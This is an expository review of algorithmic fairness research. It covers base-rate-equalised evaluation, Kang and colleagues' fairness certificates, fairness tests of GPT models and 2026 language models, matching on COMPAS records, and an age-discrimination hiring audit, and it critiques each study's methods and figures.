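Each criterion here compares the average of some function of people's features in the two groups. For demographic parity, the function is 1 for people the classifier selects and 0 for everyone else. In the lender's example, suppose the feature is each applicant's chance of repaying. The average chance is 0.5 in both groups, and half of each group has a chance above 0.5, so the criteria that compare these two quantities hold. But the average of the squared chance is 0.41 in A and 0.26 in B, so a criterion that compares that average fails.

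The proof represents the difference between the groups' distributions as an arrow in a space that can have infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction and holds if that distance is zero. If every criterion on the list holds, the arrow is perpendicular to all of their directions. But the arrow still has some length because the groups differ, so a criterion that measures along the arrow itself will fail. Matsui Smola and Smola extend the argument to calibration and to criteria that compare people with the same outcome.

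Equal base rates and equalised odds together give both groups identical tables of predictions and outcomes, but the theorem still applies because some measures also depend on features. A classifier with identical tables for groups A and B could still select mostly older people from A and mostly younger people from B.

The theorem's conclusion about fairness assumes that any difference between the groups could be a source of unfairness. If A's applicants live a mile further from the bank on average, a criterion that compares distances will fail, even if the classifier ignores distance and nobody cares about it. The theorem proves that a finite list of criteria can't rule out every difference, but it doesn't prove that the remaining differences matter morally. Matsui Smola and Smola also note an exception for limited sets of criteria. If the only concern is the averages of ten features and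 their weighted sums, ten criteria are enough.

Longer lists of criteria can still reduce the remaining difference. Matsui Smola and Smola identify the most effective criteria for a list of a given length. These follow the directions in which people's data vary most and are generally not the familiar fairness tests. On the COMPAS data, applying only two of these criteria made the remaining difference between black and white defendants too small to measure.

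## Certificates and model tests that use base-rate-fair distributions

An evaluator can reweight a data set to equal base rates in infinitely many ways, and a model may do well under one set of weights and badly under another. Kang and colleagues proposed searching all base-rate-fair distributions (their name for base-rate-equalised ones) within a set distance of the training data and treating the model's worst result as a measure of its fairness.

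Developers generally test a model on data from some target population, and those data can be unfair themselves, for example because of bias in who entered the sample. Kang and colleagues wanted a more objective test, and they chose equal base rates because demographic parity and equalised odds can then both hold. If a model still fails one of these criteria, unequal base rates can't be the reason. Kang and colleagues cite the 2016 theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues for this, although that theorem is about calibration and balance. The selection-gap identity supports the claim more directly.

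### The certificate and its distance limit

A certificate is a number that the model's average loss can't exceed on any distribution Q that meets two conditions:

- every group has the same base rate in Q
- the Hellinger distance between Q and the training distribution P is at most ρ, a limit that the evaluator chooses

Loss is a penalty for bad predictions. In the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate.

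Hellinger distance measures how much two distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1:

H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σ √(p × q))

The sum has one term for each kind of person, where p and q are that kind's shares of the two populations. If P and Q are identical, the terms add up to 1 and the distance is 0. If no kind of person appears in both, every term is 0 and the distance is 1.

When Q changes only the sizes of the cells, one term per cell is enough. For the A/B example and its reweighted version, the terms are:

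| Cell | Actual share | Reweighted share | √(p × q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's positives | 30% | 22.5% | 0.260 |
| A's negatives | 20% | 27.5% | 0.235 |
| B's positives | 15% | 22.5% | 0.184 |
| B's negatives | 35% | 27.5% | 0.310 |

They add up to 0.988, which gives a distance of 0.108. This reweighting moves 15% of the total weight from one cell to another, a larger shift than the distance may suggest.

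The nearest base-rate-fair distribution has groups of equal size and a base rate of 44.8% instead of 45%, and its distance is also 0.108 to three decimal places. If an evaluator sets ρ below that distance, there are no base-rate-fair distributions to search and the model gets no certificate.

The minimum distance depends only on the data, so the A/B classifier can't get a certificate at ρ = 0.1 even though it satisfies equalised odds exactly. Kang and colleagues, however, read a missing certificate as a sign that a model trained on such data is generally not very fair.

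### When only the cell sizes change

Sensitive shifting changes only the cells' sizes, so the model's average loss within each cell stays the same. The only unknowns are the cells' shares.

Kang and colleagues write each share as a product, k × r, where k is the group's share of the population and r is the outcome's share. This makes the base rates equal. Group A makes up k_A of the population and its positives make up k_A × r₁, so its base rate is k_A × r₁ / k_A = r₁. The same division gives r₁ for B. Conversely, if every group has the base rate r₁, A's positives must make up k_A × r₁ of the population, which is 0.5 × 0.45 = 22.5% in the reweighted example.

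Their Theorem 2 then turns the search into this problem:

maximise Σ k_g × r_y × E_gy

subject to Σ √(p_gy × k_g × r_y) ≥ 1 − ρ²

E_gy is the model's average loss in the cell with group g and outcome y, and p_gy is the cell's actual share. The k's must add up to 1, as must the r's, and none can be negative. The first line is the average loss on Q, and the second is the distance limit in a different form. The problem covers every permitted distribution and no others, so its maximum is exactly the worst average loss. Kang and colleagues call such a certificate tight.

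The A/B classifier misclassifies 20% of every cell, so changing the cell sizes cannot change its overall error rate. Its certificate is 0.2 for every ρ ≥ 0.108.

Suppose a second classifier is the same except that it misses half of B's positives. Its error rate is 24.5% in the actual population, but a search can find populations where B's positives are more common:

| Distance limit ρ | Largest possible share of B's positives | Certificate, first classifier | Certificate, second classifier |
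|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.108 | – | None | None |
| 0.108 | 22% | 20% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 20% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 20% | 36% |
| 0.79 or more | 100% | 20% | 50% |

The last row includes a population made up only of B's positives, which is of little use for comparing two groups. Kang and colleagues therefore allow an extra limit on how much the groups can differ in size. If A and B must be the same size, B's positives can't exceed half of the population, and the second classifier's certificate never rises above 35%.

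Kang and colleagues wrongly call the problem convex in their theorem, which would mean that standard software can reliably find the maximum. Their proof treats the first line as linear, but that line multiplies two unknowns, k and r. This matters for the earlier lender that selects everyone with a steady income. Its highest error rates are in two opposite cells, since it rejects 56% of B's positives and accepts 33% of A's negatives. With groups of equal size and ρ = 0.3, its worst error rate is about 35%, in a population with many of B's positives. Software that starts near a population with many of A's negatives could stop at about 26% and report that as the limit, even though the model's error rate can be higher. With two groups and two outcomes, only two of the unknowns are free, so a computer can easily avoid this by checking a fine grid of values.

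An evaluator also has to estimate the cells' losses and shares from a sample. Kang and colleagues replace each loss with an upper confidence limit and let each share vary within a range. If the first classifier's 20% error rate among B's positives came from a sample of 300 people, a certificate with 90% confidence would have to use about 29% for that cell.

### When the people within cells change too

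In general shifting, the features within cells can change too, so the model's loss in each cell is also unknown.

Kang and colleagues bound the loss in a cell after it moves, using an existing theorem that needs only the average and variance of the loss in the original cell and the distance the cell has moved. If a classifier is wrong about 20% of a cell and the cell moves by a Hellinger distance of 0.1, the error rate can rise to 32%. This happens if weight moves from people the classifier gets right to people it gets wrong.

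They then divide the possible values of k and r into small intervals, compute a limit for each combination of intervals and take the highest. This avoids the problem with multiplying unknowns, but the resulting certificate is not generally exact. With their steps of 0.005, two groups and two outcomes give up to 40,000 combinations.

It is also much higher. In the A/B example at ρ = 0.2, equalising the base rates uses only part of the distance. The rest is enough to move every cell by about 0.17, which raises the first classifier's worst error rate from 20% to at least 42%.

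### From small errors to small gaps

Proposition 1 connects the certificate to the two fairness tests. If a classifier's error rate is at most ε in every cell of a base-rate-fair distribution, then its selection gap and both error-rate gaps are at most ε on that distribution.

The two rates that equalised odds compares can each differ by at most ε between groups, because each lies in a range of width ε. The false-positive rate is the error rate among real negatives, so it lies between 0 and ε in every group. The true-positive rate is one minus the error rate among real positives, so it lies between 1 − ε and 1.

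When base rates are equal, the selection gap can't exceed the larger error-rate gap, so a limit on the error-rate gaps also limits the selection gap. If ε is 0.2, for example, the two groups' selection rates differ by at most 20 percentage points on Q, but they could differ by more in the deployment population.

Kang and colleagues also show that the limits can't be lower in general. If a model wrongly selects a fraction ε of one group's negatives and none of the other's, and nearly everyone is a real negative, then the false-positive gap is ε and the selection gap is almost as large.

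However, the proposition needs a limit for every cell, and the certificate in Theorem 2 limits only the average over all cells. A classifier that missed 89% of B's positives and made no other errors would have true-positive rates 89 points apart between the groups, but at ρ = 0.108 its certificate would be about 0.2, the same as the first A/B classifier's. In sensitive shifting, the error rate of each cell doesn't change, so an evaluator can avoid the problem by reading those rates from the original data, which requires no optimisation.

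### Experiments on six data sets

Kang and colleagues trained a small neural network on each of six data sets. These were Adult, COMPAS and four others that covered patients' risk of dying within ten years, law students' exam results, violent crime in US communities and credit risk in Germany. The groups differed by sex, race or age.

The paper tested how close the certificates were to the real worst case by generating 30,000 random base-rate-fair distributions in each setting and measuring the network's loss on them. For sensitive shifting, it drew values of k and r at random and resampled the four cells to match. The highest losses usually came close to the certificate, as they should if Theorem 2 is exact and the software has found the true maximum.

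The general shifting tests also mixed in data with features absent from the training set. The certificates still held but were further above the observed losses.

They then checked whether the certificate can distinguish a fair model from an unfair one. On Adult, they compared the trained network with an imaginary model that has the same overall error rate, 14.8%, but makes errors equally often in all four cells:

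| Distance limit ρ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only cell sizes change: trained network | 18.2% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 34.9% | 39.7% |
| Only cell sizes change: equal-error model | 14.8% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Features change too: trained network | 27.4% | 41.4% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 82.8% |
| Features change too: equal-error model | 26.6% | 40.7% | 55.3% | 69.5% | 82.4% |

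When only cell sizes change, the two models' certificates differ by 25 points at ρ = 0.5. When features can change too, they never differ by more than 0.8 points. Kang and colleagues take both results as support for using certificates to indicate fairness, but the second is weak support because almost all of that certificate measures how much harder the cases could become, which has little to do with differences between men and women.

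The general certificates are also looser than they need to be. The theorem that Kang and colleagues apply to each cell can instead be applied once to the whole population, with no condition on base rates. For a model with an error rate of 14.8%, this limits the error rate to 26.1% at ρ = 0.1, 39.4% at 0.2 and 80.8% at 0.5. These limits hold for every distribution within the distance, fair or not, and are lower than the certificates for either model.

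Kang and colleagues found their general certificate much tighter than WRM, an established limit on a model's loss when the data change. They used a simple artificial data set with two features for this comparison, because WRM needs a smooth model and uses a different measure of distance. Some of the certificate's advantage arises because it covers only the base-rate-fair distributions within a given distance, while WRM has to cover every distribution within that distance.

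### Accuracy and disparity

The Adult comparison kept overall accuracy constant. Without that control, a fairer model can have a worse certificate. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 40% of every cell in both groups, giving a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%. It satisfies equalised odds, and on any base-rate-fair distribution it also satisfies demographic parity, but its certificate is 0.4. Another classifier misclassifies 10% of A's members and 20% of B's, whatever their outcome. It fails equalised odds by 10 points, yet its certificate can't exceed 0.2 when only cell sizes change.

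The certificate is a weighted average of the cells' error rates, with weights chosen to make it as high as the distance limit allows. As ρ grows, it approaches the error rate of the worst-served cell. This can be worth measuring, since people in that cell may care more about how often the model is wrong about them than about whether it is equally wrong about others. A high certificate may mean that the model is inaccurate for everyone, so an evaluator who wants to measure disparity still has to compare the cells' error rates.

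*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) gives an upper bound on how much a classifier that satisfies demographic parity or equal opportunity can violate that criterion when the population changes by a limited amount. The bound doesn't require the new population to have equal base rates, so it suits a lender who wants to know whether a fair classifier will stay fair as the applicants change.

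### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Mintong Kang and Bo Li, who had both worked on the certificate, later helped write *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for eight kinds of problem, including toxicity, privacy leaks and unfairness. For the fairness tests, the researchers turned records from Adult into sentences and asked the models whether each person earned more than $50,000. They chose 200 people per test to produce a base-rate gap of 0, 50 or 100 points.

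With no base-rate gap and no examples in the prompt, both models treated the groups differently:

| Groups | GPT-3.5: selection gap | GPT-3.5: larger error-rate gap | GPT-4: selection gap | GPT-4: larger error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 17 points | 20 points | 21 points | 26 points |
| White and black people | 14 points | 17 points | 16 points | 28 points |
| Above and below average age | 9 points | 15 points | 14 points | 20 points |

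GPT-4 had the larger gaps throughout, although Wang and colleagues found it more accurate.

They also reported that the models became more accurate but less fair as the base-rate gap in the test set grew, and they saw this as a sign of bias towards one group. But the selection gap of any informative classifier that satisfies equalised odds grows in proportion to the base-rate gap, so a larger selection gap on a more unequal test set is not evidence of bias. With a base-rate gap of 100 points, every man in the test set has a high income and every woman a low one. Equalised odds then can't be calculated, because there are no low-income men or high-income women to compare.

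The second experiment put 32 solved examples in the prompt and varied the base-rate gap among them. The test set had equal base rates for men and women throughout:

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5: selection gap | GPT-3.5: larger error-rate gap | GPT-4: selection gap | GPT-4: larger error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 points | 20 points | 21 points | 26 points |
| 32, with no base-rate gap | 3 points | 6 points | 10 points | 12 points |
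| 32, with a gap of 50 points | 3 points | 6 points | 11 points | 14 points |
| 32, with a gap of 100 points | 12 points | 20 points | 28 points | 34 points |

The models were less fair only in the last row, where every man in the examples earns more than $50,000 and no woman does, although Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly that less balanced examples make the models less fair. Examples with a gap of 50 points led to about the same fairness as balanced ones and raised accuracy from 61.5% to 69.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 72% to 78.5% for GPT-4.

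Small differences in these tables mean little. If the 200 people are spread evenly over the four cells, each cell has only 50. For a perfectly fair model with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, the larger of the two error-rate gaps would then average about 9 points by chance.

A third experiment seems to contain an error. Wang and colleagues varied the number of balanced examples and described the test set as having a base-rate gap of 50 points. GPT-4's larger error-rate gap appears to fall from 95 points with no examples to 27 points with 16, but the figures for no examples fit a base-rate gap of 100 points. If all the men are positives, all the women are negatives and there are equally many of each, accuracy must equal one half plus half of the selection gap. GPT-4's selection gap of 71 points gives 85.5% and GPT-3.5's gap of 46 points gives 73%, which match the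 reported accuracies exactly. The figures for 16 and 32 examples don't fit this pattern.

The 95-point "gap" therefore appears to be GPT-4's true-positive rate for men minus a zero for a cell that contains no women. The fall from 26 to 12 points in the table above is a better estimate of how much balanced examples helped GPT-4, although those figures come from 32 examples instead of 16.

### Language models in 2026

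To test language models, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, built test sets from Adult, COMPAS and German credit data in which all four combinations of group and label are the same size. This sets every base rate to 50%. At that rate, equal and opposite error-rate gaps cancel in the selection gap, so it is useful that they also report error-rate gaps.

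One study tested whether a model that memorises less about individuals is also less biased. It compared VaultGemma-1B, which Google trained with a method that limits the influence of any single training example, with two ordinary models, Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-2-2B. VaultGemma showed less preference for stereotyped sentences, but its predictions about people were not reliably less biased.

Adding solved examples to the prompt made the models' predictions on Adult more accurate but introduced gaps between black and white people. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, by contrast, balanced examples narrowed the gap between men and women. One possible reason for the difference is that a very small model without examples has so little information that it gives nearly everyone the same answer, which leaves almost no gaps between groups. Tenorio and colleagues conclude that the results depend too much on the choice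 of examples to isolate a bias in the model itself.

*TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested language diffusion models, which refine many words of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right. The models predicted the incomes of 200 people from the Adult dataset, half of them men and half women. The larger error-rate gap between men and women was 12 to 14 points for three versions of LLaDA, 16 points for the commercial model Mercury Edit 2, and 33 points for Dream, which tended to predict high incomes for men.

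A sample with equal numbers of men and women can still have unequal base rates. If the sample followed Adult's usual rates, it would include about 31 high-income men and 11 high-income women. One more correct answer about a high-income woman would then change the true-positive gap by 9 points, so the differences between most of these models could easily be due to chance. A test with 50 people in each combination of sex and income would have measured the gap more precisely with the same number of questions.

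Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, object to balanced test sets. They compared eight ways of making language models fairer, mostly using GPT-4o-mini, with eight methods for traditional classifiers. On data with their natural base rates, the traditional methods were both fairer and more accurate. Li and colleagues found that earlier studies reporting better results for language models typically used test sets with equal numbers in every cell. When they balanced their own test sets the same way, the language models' fairness scores improved by 36% to 138%. They warn that such gains may not carry over to real use.

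The selection gap is expected to shrink on a balanced test set, because balancing removes the part caused by base rates. But balancing doesn't change the expected error rates, so if the error-rate gaps also shrank, the cause must be chance or some other difference between the test sets. A natural sample may have very few people in its smallest cell, which can contribute because random variation makes the measured gap larger on average.

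The 2026 studies tested mostly small or inexpensive models and none of the year's strongest. Their results are therefore poor evidence about how fairly the best current models would predict incomes or reoffending.

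## Evidence from court records and a hiring field experiment

Groups with equal base rates in a data set may still differ in age, past record or other features, and the recorded outcomes may reflect discrimination by the people who decided them. Researchers have studied the first problem by matching defendants in the COMPAS records, and the second with data from a field experiment on age discrimination in hiring.

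### Beigang's case for matched groups

In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) argues that equalised odds and predictive parity conflict because evaluators compare groups with different compositions. If one group of defendants is younger and has more prior convictions, a tool can have different error rates for the two groups while treating similar people alike. He proposes matching the groups on the relevant features before applying both criteria, so that differences in composition are not mistaken for unfair treatment. Statisticians developed matching for studies without random assignment, to make the groups they compare as similar as random assignment would have made them.

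The earlier lender that approves everyone with a steady income is a simple case. In the full population, 80% of the people it approves in each group repay, so it satisfies predictive parity, but it fails equalised odds because far more of A's members have steady incomes. Matching the groups on income makes the error rates equal, and 80% of those approved still repay, so both criteria hold without any change to the lender's rule.

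The two criteria both hold on matched groups under three conditions:

- People with the same matched features have the same chance of the outcome in both groups.
- The classifier selects people with the same matched features at the same rate in both groups.
- Among people with the same matched features, the prediction carries no further information about the outcome.

If w(x) is the share of each matched group that has features x, then

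P(Ŷ, Y | G = g) = Σ w(x) × P(Ŷ | x) × P(Y | x)

No term on the right-hand side depends on the group, so the two groups have identical tables of predictions and outcomes, and demographic parity also holds.

The first condition is demanding because the matched features must account for the whole base-rate gap. If wealth also affects repayment and the evaluator has no data on it, the matched groups may still have different base rates, and the criteria can conflict again. Matching also requires people from both groups with each combination of features. Someone must decide which features are relevant, and any disparity those features explain is then not counted as unfair. Beigang's doctoral thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), also narrows the claim by treating both criteria as tests of predictions and the fairness of the resulting allocation as a separate problem.

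A stronger version of the claim concerns classifiers that violate the second condition. *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* (Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, 2024) summarises Beigang as holding that on perfectly matched groups, a truly unfair system would fail both criteria to the same extent. This is wrong if predictive parity covers only the people selected. Suppose the lender rejects a random half of the people it would have approved from the matched group B. B's true-positive rate falls from 80% to 40% and its false-positive rate from 20% to 10%, so equalised odds fails. But 80% of the people approved still repay in both groups, so predictive parity holds despite the discrimination.

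Comparing the rejected applicants as well would reveal it, because 20% of those rejected in A would have repaid, compared with 40% in B. If two groups have equal base rates, and an informative classifier has the same share of real positives in each group, both among the selected and among the unselected, then its error rates must also be equal across the groups. This may not hold for scores, even when base rates are equal. A lender could give A's members accurate scores of 0.8 or 0.2 and everyone in B a score of 0.5. Each score would be right on average, but B's reliable borrowers would have lower scores on average than A's.

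### A reply about the impossibility theorem

Philosophers seem to have published little in reply to Beigang. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, object to his statement of the 2016 theorem but do not challenge matching itself. They say he presents the theorem as a conflict between two criteria for scores. The first requires that, among people with the same score, the share of real positives be the same in every group, even if that share differs from the score. The second requires that, among people with the same outcome, the distribution of scores be the same in every group.

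Kleinberg and colleagues proved their theorem for calibration and average scores. Nielsen and Stewart give a counterexample to the version they attribute to Beigang. In their example, two groups have base rates of two-thirds and one-half, and in both groups every real positive scores 0.8 and every real negative scores 0.75. Both criteria hold, although the scores are far from perfect.

The counterexample matters little in practice because a cutoff between 0.75 and 0.8 would predict every outcome correctly. When base rates differ, every counterexample has to separate positives from negatives in this way. If some positives and negatives had the same score, and people with the same outcome had the same distribution of scores in both groups, a larger share of the people with that score would be positive in the group with the higher base rate.

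Nielsen and Stewart prefer weakening calibration to changing the groups under comparison. Their criterion, called spanning, requires only that a group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores of its members. The A/B classifier satisfies it automatically, because it gives some people in each group a 0 and others a 1. Spanning and equalised odds can therefore both hold when base rates differ, but spanning rules out little beyond cases such as scoring every member of a group above the group's base rate. Nielsen and Stewart don't present it as sufficient for fairness.

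### Matching the COMPAS records

Honenberger and colleagues tested matching on 8,732 records of black and white defendants in Florida. Their records come from a different ProPublica file than the earlier COMPAS figures, so the rates differ. Like ProPublica, they counted a score of 5 or more as a positive prediction.

For one matched set, they drew 1,000 pairs of records, each with one black and one white defendant of the same sex and age, with the same charge and number of prior convictions. For battery and theft charges separately, they sorted defendants into 18 types by sex, age band and number of prior convictions (none, one, or more than one), then deleted or added records until each type was equally common in both groups. The table gives their main results. The base rates, listed for black and then white defendants, are calculated from the other rates they report.

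| Records | Base rates | Selection gap | Sum of error-rate gaps | Gap in predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40%, 29% | 24.1 points | 42.3 points | 5.1 points |
| All, matched exactly in pairs | 29%, 24% | 9.1 points | 14.0 points | 2.6 points |
| Battery | 35%, 22% | 20.2 points | 35.8 points | 8.2 points |
| Battery, matched by deleting records | 32%, 25% | 13.7 points | 24.5 points | 4.5 points |
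| Theft | 40%, 40% | 15.1 points | 29.6 points | 3.5 points |
| Theft, matched by adding records | 39%, 41% | 8.3 points | 17.1 points | 4.0 points |

The fourth column shows their measure of equalised odds, the sum of the false-positive and false-negative gaps. Exact matching cut this sum from 0.423 to 0.140 and the selection gap from 0.241 to 0.091. But in all ten data sets they examined, black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have a high score.

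Most of this reduction did not come from equalising base rates. If Honenberger and colleagues had reweighted the original records to equal base rates, the error rates would have stayed the same and the selection gap would still have been between 20 and 22 points, whatever common rate they chose. Matching lowered the gap to 9 points because it also changed which defendants were in each cell.

The exactly matched set doesn't represent the original defendants well, however. Exact matches are easiest to find for young people with short records, so the share of defendants under 25 rose from 21% to 38%, and the share with more than one prior conviction fell from 51% to 20%. Some records appear up to seven times. Honenberger and colleagues recommend against using this set, so its large reductions are weak evidence. The sample is also small. Even if all 2,000 records came from different people, the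 margin of error on its false-negative gap of 5.5 points would be more than 8 points either way.

A second set of pairs, matched on broad bands of age and prior convictions, had the opposite problem. Three-quarters of its defendants had more than one prior conviction, 93% were men, and some records appeared up to ten times. Its selection gap was 16 points. Honenberger and colleagues recommend against using this set too.

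The battery and theft sets stayed much closer to the records they came from. The theft records are especially useful because black and white defendants had equal base rates before any matching. An informative classifier could have satisfied both demographic parity and equalised odds on them, but COMPAS missed demographic parity by 15 points and each half of equalised odds by 13 to 16 points. Unequal base rates cannot explain these gaps. Age probably explains part of them, since 45% of black defendants charged with theft were under 25, against 25% of white defendants. Matching on sex, age band and prior convictions roughly halved the selection gap, leaving 8 points unexplained.

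### Whether the two criteria came to agree

Honenberger and colleagues measured the conflict between the criteria by subtracting the gap in predictive value from the sum of the error-rate gaps. Exact matching reduced the result from 0.373 to 0.114, and they conclude that matching partly resolves the impossibility in practice. This is weak evidence that the criteria agree, because the measure falls whenever the error-rate gaps fall. On the theft records, the gap in predictive value grew slightly after matching.

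A better sign of agreement is whether both criteria suggest bias against the same group. In the full data they do not, as in the original COMPAS dispute. The error rates suggest that the tool was too harsh on black defendants, but 49% of black and 44% of white defendants with high scores reoffended, which suggests that it was too harsh on white defendants. In the theft records, black defendants with high scores reoffended less often than white ones, so both criteria suggest that the tool was too harsh on black defendants. This was true even before matching. The result supports Beigang's view that the disagreement comes from comparing unlike groups, although here equal base rates were enough to remove the disagreement, and the gaps were still far from equal in size.

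Honenberger and colleagues caution that the smaller gaps could reflect either a fairer comparison or a bias that matching introduced. They worry that features missing from the records, such as socio-economic status, may affect both COMPAS scores and reoffending. They also point out that race can influence the features used for matching. If police profiling gave some black defendants longer records, matching on prior convictions compares them with white defendants who offended more but have the same record, and the analysis understates the unfairness. Profiling would also affect the outcome, since the data count a new arrest or charge as reoffending, and matching on the recorded features would not correct this.

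### A field experiment on age and hiring

Researchers can measure discrimination in recorded hiring outcomes with an audit study, in which they send out applications that are alike on average except for one characteristic, such as age, and compare the responses. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a large audit study by Neumark, Burn and Button (2019), who sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in retail sales, office administration, cleaning and security in 11 US cities. Each fictitious applicant was aged 29–31, 49–51 or 64–66, with comparable skills and experience at each age.

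Employers discriminated substantially against older applicants. Compared with the youngest applicants, callback rates were 18% lower for the middle age group and 35% lower for the oldest. Sariola and colleagues combined the two older groups, which gave callback rates of 19% for younger applicants and 14% for older ones.

They then took the role of a firm that trains a classifier on its past decisions. The classifier predicts whether an employer would call the applicant back, so callbacks replace the real outcome, Y, and the callback rates are the base rates. Sariola and colleagues' 2025 preprint lists 18 features, including age group, gender, college, typing speed, Spanish and the absence of two deliberate typos.

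The two models tested were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a small neural network. In each test, the 16% of applicants with the highest scores counted as selected, to match the employers' overall callback rate. Both models predicted callbacks poorly. Given one applicant who got a callback and one who didn't, the random forest ranked them correctly about 58% of the time and the neural network about 59%. Each model was about 78% accurate, while predicting that nobody would get a callback would have been 84% accurate.

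To equalise base rates in the training data, Sariola and colleagues randomly deleted about 29% of the older applicants without callbacks, which made the callback rates match. They tried no other resampling method. Their main fairness measure was the false-positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, so a positive number means the classifier favours younger applicants.

### How biased labels affect training and testing

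If employers rejected some older applicants because of their age, the data label people who deserved a callback as negatives. Deleting older rejected applicants at random removes only some of these errors, and it keeps the younger applicants who got callbacks only because they were young. The classifier therefore still learns from some wrong labels, even though the base rates are now equal.

The same errors distort the test. Sariola and colleagues give an example with 100 applicants in each age group who received no callback. A classifier selects 30 of the younger applicants and 20 of the older ones, so the false-positive rates differ by 10 points. Suppose that another 20 younger applicants received callbacks they should not have had, and that the classifier selected 15 of them. Correcting their labels raises the younger group's false-positive rate to 45/120, or 37.5%. Suppose also that 20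 of the 100 older applicants should have had callbacks, and that the classifier selected 15 of them. Correcting their labels lowers the older group's rate to 5/80, or 6.25%. The gap is now about 31 points, although the classifier's decisions haven't changed.

Nobody knows which individual labels are wrong in the real data. The experiment does give an estimate of how many are, because comparable applicants should get callbacks at the same rate at any age. To decide whose labels to change, Sariola and colleagues estimated an individual treatment effect for each applicant, which is the change in the chance of a callback from being younger:

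τ(x) = E[Y(1) | X = x] − E[Y(0) | X = x]

Here Y(1) is the outcome if an applicant with features x is younger, and Y(0) is the outcome if the same applicant is older. Employers respond to only one version of an applicant, so the other outcome has to be estimated. The virtual twins method trains a random forest on all the applicants and uses it to make two predictions per résumé, one for each age group. If it predicts a 25% chance of a callback for the younger version and 15% for the older, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. Individual estimates make sense because discrimination varies between applicants. For example, according to the preprint, older women faced about twice as much discrimination as older men in retail sales.

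The correction removes a callback from the younger applicant with the largest estimated effect, gives one to an older applicant, and repeats until the callback rates are equal. On the full data, this would change about 400 labels in each group and bring both rates to 15.6%.

### The disparity after equalising

The table shows the random forest's false-positive gap in percentage points. For the last column, Sariola and colleagues first doubled the discrimination in the data by deleting older applicants who had received callbacks, which widened the gap in callback rates from about 5 points to 10.

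| Training data | Test labels | Original discrimination | Discrimination doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | +3.8 | – |
| Base rates equalised | Unchanged | −3.1 | −3.8 |
| Base rates equalised | Corrected | +4.2 | +13.3 |
| Labels corrected | Corrected | +1.7 | +4.9 |

Equalising the base rates seems to have removed the bias against older applicants, and even reversed it slightly, when bias is measured against the employers' own decisions. The bias remains when it is measured against the corrected labels, where the neural network trained on equalised data had a gap of 9.5 points. This gap is the source of the study's headline figure of roughly 10%.

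Training the random forest on corrected labels left a gap of 1.7 points, compared with 4.2 points when base rates were equalised, but lowered its ranking score by about one point. The comparison gives the new method an advantage because the same procedure produced the labels for both training and testing.

Reweighting the test applicants and correcting their labels both equalise the base rates (here, callback rates), but they lead to opposite conclusions about which age group the classifier favours. Reweighting would leave the gap in false-positive rates at −3.1 points, because it does not change those rates. With corrected labels, the gap is +4.2 points.

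### How far to trust the corrected labels

The remaining gap depends on which labels the correction changes. Changing labels at random within each group would have moved the gap by less than a point, because such a weak classifier selects people with and without callbacks at similar rates. The field experiment supports the number of corrections, but the choice of whose labels to correct comes from a model. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may introduce new biases.

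One step of the published algorithm looks wrong. It gives callbacks to the older applicants for whom age had the smallest estimated effect, although the aim is to help those whom age hurt most. This may be a misprint, but if the code does the same, the corrected labels favour older applicants whom the classifier probably rated highly anyway. Removing them from the negatives would lower the false-positive rate for older applicants and make the disparity look larger. The features also include the type of résumé, such as "young" or "old", so changing only the age group may leave part of the age signal in place.

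The reported change is also too large for relabelling alone to explain, so the two evaluations must differ in some other way. If the classifier's predictions stay the same, changing about 400 labels in each group can raise the younger group's false-positive rate by at most 3.6 points and lower the older group's by at most 1.9. The gap can therefore move by at most 5.5 points, but the table shows a move of 7.3, from −3.1 to +4.2. With discrimination doubled, the limit is about 11 points, but the reported move is 17. Biased labels can clearly hide discrimination, but the 10% figure is much less certain than the discrimination in the employers' decisions.

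The experiment also allows a test for age bias that does not need corrected labels. Because the résumés are comparable at every age, a classifier that ignores age should select about the same share of each age group, so a gap in selection rates is direct evidence that age affects its decisions. The random forest trained on equalised data may have slightly favoured older applicants. Its false-positive rate was 3.1 points higher for them, and since most applicants are negatives, it probably selected a larger share of them overall.

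*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) cites the 10% result as a reason to report several fairness measures, including demographic parity and equalised odds. Reporting several measures would help with audit data, where demographic parity measures discrimination without using the labels. It may not help with ordinary data, where a gap in selection rates could come from real differences between applicants and every measure of error rates relies on the same biased labels.

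### When applicants are no longer comparable

Sariola and colleagues also used the experiment to imitate ordinary hiring data, in which applicants of different ages also differ in other ways. Employers were more likely to call back applicants who listed Spanish, and the original study had made this skill equally common at all ages. Sariola and colleagues deleted selected résumés to make it more common among younger applicants. In the most extreme version, 90% of younger and 10% of older applicants listed Spanish.

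Training on equalised base rates produced even more contradictory results. The random forest's false-positive gap was about −8 points on the employers' labels and +14.5 on the corrected ones, and the neural network's was −11 and +27. Even training on corrected labels left a bias towards younger applicants.

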